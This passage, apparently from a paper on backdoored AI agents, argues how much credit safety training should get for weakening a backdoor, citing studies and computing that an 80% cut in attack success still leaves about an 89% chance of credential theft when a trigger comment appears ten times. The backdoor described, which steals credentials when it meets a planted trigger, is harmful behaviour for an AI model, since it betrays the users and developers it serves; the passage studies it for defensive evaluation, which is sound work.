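These conditions may seem too strict. Few developers could meet all six today, and an analysis that gives later training no credit would treat a carefully trained agent as no safer than one straight from the supplier. Yet clean instruction data made one of Souly and colleagues' backdoors almost completely ineffective, and clean preference data did the same to the backdoors in Sanderson and colleagues' models. A company that gets no credit for such training may also have less reason to do it.

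The objection is right that a safety analysis should give some weight to a measured reduction. If a developer finds that its pipeline cuts the ASR of a test backdoor from 100% to 20%, the analysis should record that result, along with the kind of backdoor, the test conditions and whether the payload returned after retraining. The six conditions matter when the developer relies on training as a reason to approve release. Comparing training methods or choosing between two candidate models does not require all six, because even an uncertain reduction can show which option is better.

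The value of the reduction then depends on how the harm accumulates. If the payload is an insult, a fall in ASR from 100% to 20% prevents about four-fifths of the insults and most of the harm. For stolen credentials, one success may be enough. If the trigger appears ten times and each appearance has an independent 20% chance of producing the payload, the chance of at least one theft is

1 − 0.8^10 ≈ 89%

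The same 80% reduction in attack success rate (ASR) lowers the chance of a theft from 100% to 20% if the trigger appears once, but only to 89% if it appears ten times. An attacker who can put the trigger comment in many files will usually get more than one attempt, so the company would need a far lower ASR to rely on training alone. To keep the chance of a theft below 1% over ten appearances, the ASR would have to be about 0.1%. To support that figure for even one known backdoor, the company would need to run roughly 3,000 tests with the trigger and never see the payload.
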